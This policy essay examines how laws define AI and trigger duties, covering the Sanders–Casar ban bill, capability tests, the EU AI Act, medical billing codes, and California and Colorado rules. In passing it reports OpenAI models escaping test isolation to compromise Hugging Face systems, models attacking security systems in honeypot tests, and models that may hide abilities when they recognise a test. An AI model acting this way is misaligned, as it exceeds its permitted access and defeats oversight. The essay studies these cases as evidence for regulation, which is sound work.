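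One listed trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Reason accepts that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly". If AI accounted for just over half of the extra speed, it would have raised the pace by a little more than 50%. That is a large increase for a research field, but it might not meet the "greatly" threshold in a criminal statute.

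According to Reason, the word "automate" is harder for a developer to get around. That depends on how much of the research process a system has to automate to be covered by the bill. If it has to automate the whole process, a model that works under human direction might be legal. If automating any part is enough, the bill would ban software that tunes a model's settings automatically, which researchers were using long before ChatGPT. The sponsors seem to favour a broad reading, because they complained in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

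The same press release objected that models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Some OpenAI models have done so. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand agents were involved and that they were looking for answers to their assignment.

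GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the incident, is harder to classify. The bill bans systems that "display" a trait, which could refer to what a model can do or what it tends to do. Astra probably has the trait under the first reading, because it has the skills to break into a network. It may not under the second, because it never tried to get around its restrictions in the tests OpenAI designed after the incident.

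Reason's main objection looks right, since the bill would probably ban AI that people already use. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer could face prosecution for ignoring a serious risk that its model had one of these traits. A court might strike down the criminal provisions as too vague, because the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence gives developers very little notice of what is illegal. The ban on possession might also apply to someone who had downloaded a capable model to a home computer.

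The sponsors' best answer is that they mean to cover today's models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. A law that applied only once superintelligence existed could not do that. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a supporter's petition, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as saying that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone could prove a system was superintelligent, it might be too late to act.

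This is a good argument for regulating models before they reach the threshold, but a less convincing one for banning their possession. Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, giving experts time to interpret the boundaries. It also provides for developers to remove dangerous capabilities under supervision, which would soften the ban if it worked. But AI research and ordinary software work require much the same programming skills, so removing a model's ability to do one could ruin its ability to do the other.

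The bill's name is a more basic problem. A voter who hears "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" will probably assume that it doesn't cover the chatbot they use at work. If the sponsors intend to ban that chatbot's underlying model, the title misleads the public much as an exaggerated product name does, except that it understates the bill's reach.

### Why tests make difficult legal triggers

More precise drafting would help with some of this, but even a well-defined ability is hard to measure. Tests go out of date quickly. Henry de Zoete, head of the AI Security Institute, said his staff had expected the Zero Energy test to "hold for a lot longer", but OpenAI's models beat it the first time the institute tested them.

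An easy test can still work as a legal trigger. It can't rank the leading models once they all score 100%, but a law that depends only on whether a model passes doesn't require a ranking. Contamination is a bigger worry, because a model that has memorized the answers could trigger a duty without having the ability being tested. Publishing the test makes this more likely, but keeping it secret makes it harder for a developer to know whether its model would trigger the duty.

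METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) describes the wider problem of testing models as they improve. It measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, testers would need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. They would also have to pay skilled people to attempt those tasks, or guess how long people would take.

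Results also depend on how much time, money and equipment the tester supplies. The Zero Energy figures show how much this could affect a legal rule. The next table applies three invented pass marks to the same results.

| Pass mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the network in any run | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Median time under 24 hours | Fails | Fails | Passes |
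| Median cost under $100 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Under the last of the three, a law would treat GPT-6.2 Astra the same as a model that never succeeded, though all three sound sensible. A criminal or a foreign government would readily spend more than $100. A statute also has to specify which version of a model counts. The Astra results that OpenAI published for the rebuilt exploit benchmark came from a version for approved security work, and the default version would presumably refuse many of the same tasks.

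A capability test is also reliable only if the model tries to do well. Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and one that recognized a test might hide an ability or behave unusually well. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's training may have made it more trustworthy, as OpenAI believes, but a model that was better at recognizing such tests could get the same score.

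According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists "scheming behavior", such as hiding true capabilities, among adverse AI incidents. But a regulator can act on hidden capabilities only after someone discovers them. Until then, the developer would have an honest test result below the threshold and no duty to do anything.

Developers often run the tests themselves. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, picked the tests and decided what the results meant. A company can save money and avoid delay by rating its model too low. It might also be tempted to rate the model too high, since "Critical" suggests a very powerful product. Astra's rating was costly, though, because OpenAI held back a model it could have sold sooner.

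### Outside testers, ranges and earlier duties

Supporters of capability thresholds can reasonably reply that outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest. OpenAI itself wants governments to have stronger institutions for testing models before release, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require independent assessments "to the extent feasible". But outside testing can come late. The AI Security Institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra three months after OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September. The institute did test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. Evaluators can also reach different conclusions, as the institute and Irregular did, so a law would still need to specify who makes the final decision.

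To help with the problem of effort, developers could report a range of results instead of a single score, showing how a model performed with different budgets, tools and time limits, and with its safeguards on and off. A regulator could then use the best result to assess the risk from determined attackers, and the ordinary version's result to assess the risk from careless customers. A range doesn't remove the need for a threshold, but it makes it harder for a developer to stay below one by ending the test early.

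Some legal duties can begin before anyone is sure that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Before OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it was already strengthening its protections while it gathered more evidence. A statute could likewise require extra security and outside testing once a developer can no longer show that its model is safely below the threshold. Developers would then have less reason to avoid finding out what their models can do, because an inconclusive test would no longer free them from these duties.

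The precursor traits are one attempt to decide where early duties should start. If meeting a loose early trigger only means more testing, a developer whose model is wrongly judged to meet it loses some money and time, but under the Sanders–Casar bill the same mistake could make it a crime to possess the model.

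## How to write a definition that holds up

Better definitions may not fix the problems with bills like Sanders and Casar's. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that robots and AI are so varied, and change so quickly, that even a careful definition is likely to cover too much, cover too little or soon become irrelevant.

Casey and Lemley give the example of a 1980s cybersecurity statute about "federal interest computers", a term that technically covers many refrigerators (Insurance Journal, 2019). They also point to federal vehicle safety standards that assume a human driver, which could one day keep self-driving cars off the road even if they are the best drivers.

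Casey and Lemley's main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Congress did this in the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016. To stop scalpers from buying up tickets with bots, it restricted ways of getting around the security checks on ticketing websites. The Act doesn't define a bot, so a scalper can't escape it by arguing that his program is too simple to be one. Where the law has to separate robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would decide case by case, and they trust courts more than legislators to do this. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to treat it as temporary.

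This is good advice for a law that punishes an act, but it helps less when a duty begins before anyone has done anything wrong. California could not have based its permit system for autonomous cars on a rule against unsafe driving, because it had to know which cars needed a permit before they went on the road. Case-by-case decisions also give little guidance if they don't bind other courts, as with the Ninth Circuit's two unpublished rulings on Tesla.

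In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) also opposes using "AI" to decide what a law covers, but he would replace it with narrower terms. He argues that a legal definition should not cover too much or too little, and that it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. He finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. Many of them compare AI with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define. Others require a system to achieve its goals, which would leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians.

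Schuett suggests starting with the risk that a law is meant to reduce and asking what causes it. The cause might be how developers made a system, what people use it for or what it can do. An ability is rarely enough to define a system by itself, since vending machines and industrial robots can both move physical objects. He therefore prefers to combine these elements, for example in a law that covers facial recognition only if it is used for law enforcement and the system learned from labelled examples.

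His method is harder to apply to general systems, which are not built for a particular use. Schuett doubts that anyone can define AGI precisely enough for a law, and suggests regulating abilities that could lead to it, much as Sanders and Casar later tried to do with their precursor traits. But he defines one such ability, recursive self-improvement, as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", which arguably covers a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

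### What fixed rules are good for

People need to know what the law requires before they act. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", and EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. Leaving a vague term to the courts doesn't remove this problem because, as Schuett points out, judges would have to develop tests that meet the same requirements as a good definition.

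A fixed rule also makes it easier to treat similar companies alike. If the rule had depended only on whether the software could steer through a junction, the DMV would have found it harder to require a permit from Uber but not from Tesla.

Whether a precise rule is worth the effort depends partly on how many people will use it. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, which get their content only after people have acted. "Do not exceed 30 mph" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out beforehand what it requires.

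Suppose a precise rule costs a government $2 million more to write than a general standard but saves each company $20,000 in legal advice. The savings cover the extra cost once 100 companies have used the rule. A precise rule would therefore be well worth writing in a law for thousands of online shops, but perhaps not in one for five frontier AI developers.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also favour standards for frontier AI, though for different reasons. They propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules over time. They argue that the risks are still poorly understood and that frontier AI developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. They accept that principles cost more to enforce, and want governments to build expertise urgently.

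But Schuett and colleagues also say that a company has to know whether a law applies to it before it must comply. A broad duty can therefore work reasonably well in a law with a precise scope, but a law is much harder to comply with when both the duty and the scope are vague.

### The EU's "AI system"

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system begins with a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a test that almost all software passes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say that this phrase excludes systems designed to work solely under full manual control. Under the guidelines, software is autonomous enough even if a person types in every input, as long as that person doesn't specify the exact output. By this standard alone, a pocket calculator would arguably qualify, because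 someone who enters 17 × 23 has not told it to display 391.

The next part of the definition excludes nothing, because it says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. Most of the narrowing comes from a later requirement, that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 6 February 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025)), four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted them formally in July. The adopted text leaves out four kinds of software:

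- programs that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or a database that finds last month's customers;
- classical heuristics, or hand-written rules of thumb, such as those in a traditional chess program;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

These exclusions clearly cover spreadsheets, but less obvious cases are still difficult. The guidelines list search methods among the techniques that can make software AI, then exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart.

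The guidelines also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Read literally, this could exempt a machine-learning system because it works badly, even if a bank relies on it to refuse loans. Schuett's objection about the car that can't recognise pedestrians is similar. However, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and the guidelines are not binding.

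The breadth of the definition causes fewer problems than it might, because being an AI system triggers few duties by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, and the heavier duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. In a later version of his paper, Schuett called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell" for much the same reason. A company whose product has no regulated use can often ignore the definition. But if an employer uses a simple scoring formula to choose between job applicants, whether the Act applies may depend on the definition.

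### How medical billing codes classify AI

American doctors describe their services to insurers with a set of codes called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association publishes. An appendix to the codes, *CPT Appendix S*, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous software. It leaves "AI" undefined, on the grounds that the term is neither sufficient nor necessary to describe what any product is for. The table summarises the current version, from May 2026.

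| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score or a conclusion | Interpret the data and write the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without an independent conclusion | Use the measure in deciding on the patient's care |
| Autonomous, Level I | A definitive diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Accept or reject it |
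| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that takes effect unless someone stops it | Stop it in time if it is wrong |
| Autonomous, Level III | Treatment or other management that the software starts automatically | Review how well it is working, and intervene if necessary |

Even the most autonomous software in this scheme has a supervisor. "Autonomous" means that the software reaches its conclusions without a clinician's involvement at the time, and the level specifies what the clinician has to do about them. A doctor who sees "Level II" learns that something will happen to her patient unless she prevents it, which is much more than she would learn from "varying levels of autonomy".

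The scheme still makes some awkward distinctions. "Risk for" is typical wording for assistive software, but a "risk score" is augmentative, so a program that reports that a patient is at risk for heart failure could be in a different category from one that gives the same patient a risk score of 7 out of 10. Some wording has also changed category. The American Medical Association's *Appendix S* for 2025 gave the likelihood of disease as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but the 2026 version associates "likelihood of" with assistive software.

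The earlier version of the taxonomy sorted products by whether the machine detected, analysed or interpreted data. The new one puts more weight on the output, which a reviewer can examine without knowing how the software produced it. The American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that more than four years of applications had shown a need for clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative software. The number of classified codes had grown from one to 43.

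Legislators can copy the questions in this scheme more easily than the institution behind it. A panel examines each application for a new code, and the people who use the categories are mostly doctors, insurers and manufacturers. A wrong category may lead to a wrong payment, but it doesn't create criminal liability. The categories also don't determine who is liable if the software misses a tumour.

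### Drafting choices

A statute that uses the word "autonomous" should name the task, the conditions in which the system performs it, and the person who has to intervene. Otherwise a system can qualify because it is independent in some trivial way. For example, "buys office supplies costing up to $500 without an employee's approval" is a better description than "autonomous purchasing agent" because a company can check whether a system does that.

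The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted a definition of AI from its rules for automated decisions about consumers. An early version, the *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, had defined AI as something that "varies in its levels of autonomy". One commenter worried that, without the definition, companies would claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology, including AI, that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making.

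The final rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces a human decision, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

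Critics of the narrower rules fear that companies will avoid them by using reviewers who supervise "in name only", in the words of Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*. The three conditions make this harder, but someone has to check that companies meet them. If a reviewer approves 10,000 rejections in a row at four seconds each, her job title should be weak evidence of real supervision.

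A statute should also say whether a system's design, its marketing or its actual use determines its category, because these can conflict. Full Self-Driving was designed as a Level 2 system, but its name suggested a higher level, and users of Anthropic's programming agent chose how closely to supervise it. The best choice depends on the duty. Marketing is the natural basis for a rule about names, design for a duty to test a product before sale, and actual use for a duty to supervise it.

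The law should also name who will apply the definition and what evidence they will consider. The AGI panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on had no published criteria. For an AI agent, useful evidence would include records of what it did, who approved each action and what the approver saw. A company that controls those records should have to produce them, because otherwise it could win by not keeping any.

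Examining every system closely takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with a simple filter. The EU does this by presuming systemic risk based on the amount of compute used, while letting the developer argue otherwise. Colorado's new law on automated decisions filters by function instead. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* explains that the law defines the technology broadly, as anything that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Its main duties apply only if the technology is used to "materially influence a consequential decision". The law also excludes some tools by name, including calculators, databases and certain spreadsheets, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*.

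Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter then reads every file and can change the order. The software would probably fall outside California's definition, because the recruiter is really involved in the decision. Colorado could still regulate it if the ranking materially influenced who got the job. California's test gives companies a reason to keep a competent human in the process. Colorado's test covers more cases where the human mostly follows the software, but companies will argue about how much influence is "material".

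Businesses in California must comply from 1 January 2027 (Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*). Colorado's law takes effect the same day unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). There is no record yet of how either test works in practice.

Any definition of AI will need updating, and Casey and Lemley make a good case for giving that job to a regulator. The American Medical Association could revise its categories without asking Congress, whereas California's legislature has to amend its compute threshold itself. But a regulator with this power could extend a law much further than intended, so legislators should limit what the regulator can change and let companies appeal. Changes should apply only to future conduct, because a company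 can't comply with a definition that didn't exist when it acted.

The label should not decide who pays for harm. Otherwise, makers would call their systems "autonomous" if the word reduced their liability and avoid it if the word increased their liability, without changing anything else. California's AB 316 removes the incentive to use the word by barring the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously. Colorado relies on its existing anti-discrimination law, which applies whatever a company calls its software. But the state also abolished a specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026), so the simpler rule may have left rejected applicants with less protection.

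### A sample definition and five cases

Suppose a legislature wants companies to record what an AI agent does, and to give users a way to stop it, whenever the agent acts unsupervised. The following definition is an invented illustration and does not come from any law:

> An autonomous AI agent is a computer system designed to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

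This definition covers even an ordinary digital thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to reach a set temperature without asking anyone. It is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that only answers questions, because sending an answer could count as an action.

A different problem arises with a programming agent that can be set to ask for permission before every step. One programmer might use that setting and read each request, while another turns it off and leaves the agent working on a company's live website overnight. The definition treats the two programmers alike because the agent's design is the same, although only the first is supervising the agent.

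The last case is a shopping service that, like Nate, secretly has people complete orders it says are automated. The definition doesn't cover the service because no computer system chooses the actions. This exclusion is accurate, but it means the company has no duty to keep the records that would expose the deception.

A revised version deals with most of this:

> A computer system is an autonomous AI agent while it meets all three of the following conditions. First, it chooses its own steps towards a goal instead of following steps a person has laid down. Second, those steps can change something beyond its conversation with the user, such as files, money or equipment. Third, no person with the knowledge, time and authority to refuse reviews each change before it takes effect. If a seller advertises a system as working without approval, the regulator may presume that it meets these conditions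 until the seller's records show otherwise.

| Case | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Covered | Not covered, because a person laid down the rule it follows |
| Chatbot that only answers | Unclear | Not covered, because it can't change anything beyond the conversation |
| Programming agent, approved at each step | Covered | Not covered, if the approvals are genuine |
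| The same agent, left overnight | Covered | Covered |
| Service secretly run by people | Not covered | Presumed covered, if the seller advertises it as working without approval |

The definition excludes the chatbot, but a customer it misled, as Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, could still bring a claim, because the definition decides only who must keep records and provide a stop button. Under the presumption, the shopping service can either accept the duties of a company with a real agent or escape them by producing records that show its advertising was false.

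The revision makes the law more burdensome to follow. If the programming agent makes 400 changes in a night and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, genuine approval takes three hours and 20 minutes. Many customers would rather let the agent run and have the seller comply with the law. That may suit the legislature, but customers who want to approve each step will find the work tedious, and some will stop reading the changes.

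The seller also can't tell from the product's design when the law applies, because that depends on a setting the customer can turn off. The safest course for the seller is to record everything, including private work the law was never meant to cover. A small company might find it harder than a large one to pay for the storage and security.

This definition also leaves more room for dispute. The third condition depends on what a reviewer knew and how long she had, so two officials could disagree about the same approvals. An agent that works overnight on an isolated copy of the website might not be covered if the isolation holds and a programmer reviews the result in the morning, but OpenAI's models have escaped from isolated environments. This much uncertainty is tolerable when the penalty is an order to keep better records, but it would be hard to defend in a criminal law.

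The revised definition also still covers some thermostats. A thermostat that learns a household's habits and sets its own heating schedule meets the definition because it chooses its steps and controls equipment without anyone's approval. The regulator could exempt it by name, as Colorado's legislature did with calculators, but would then face the same decision about the next household device that learns.
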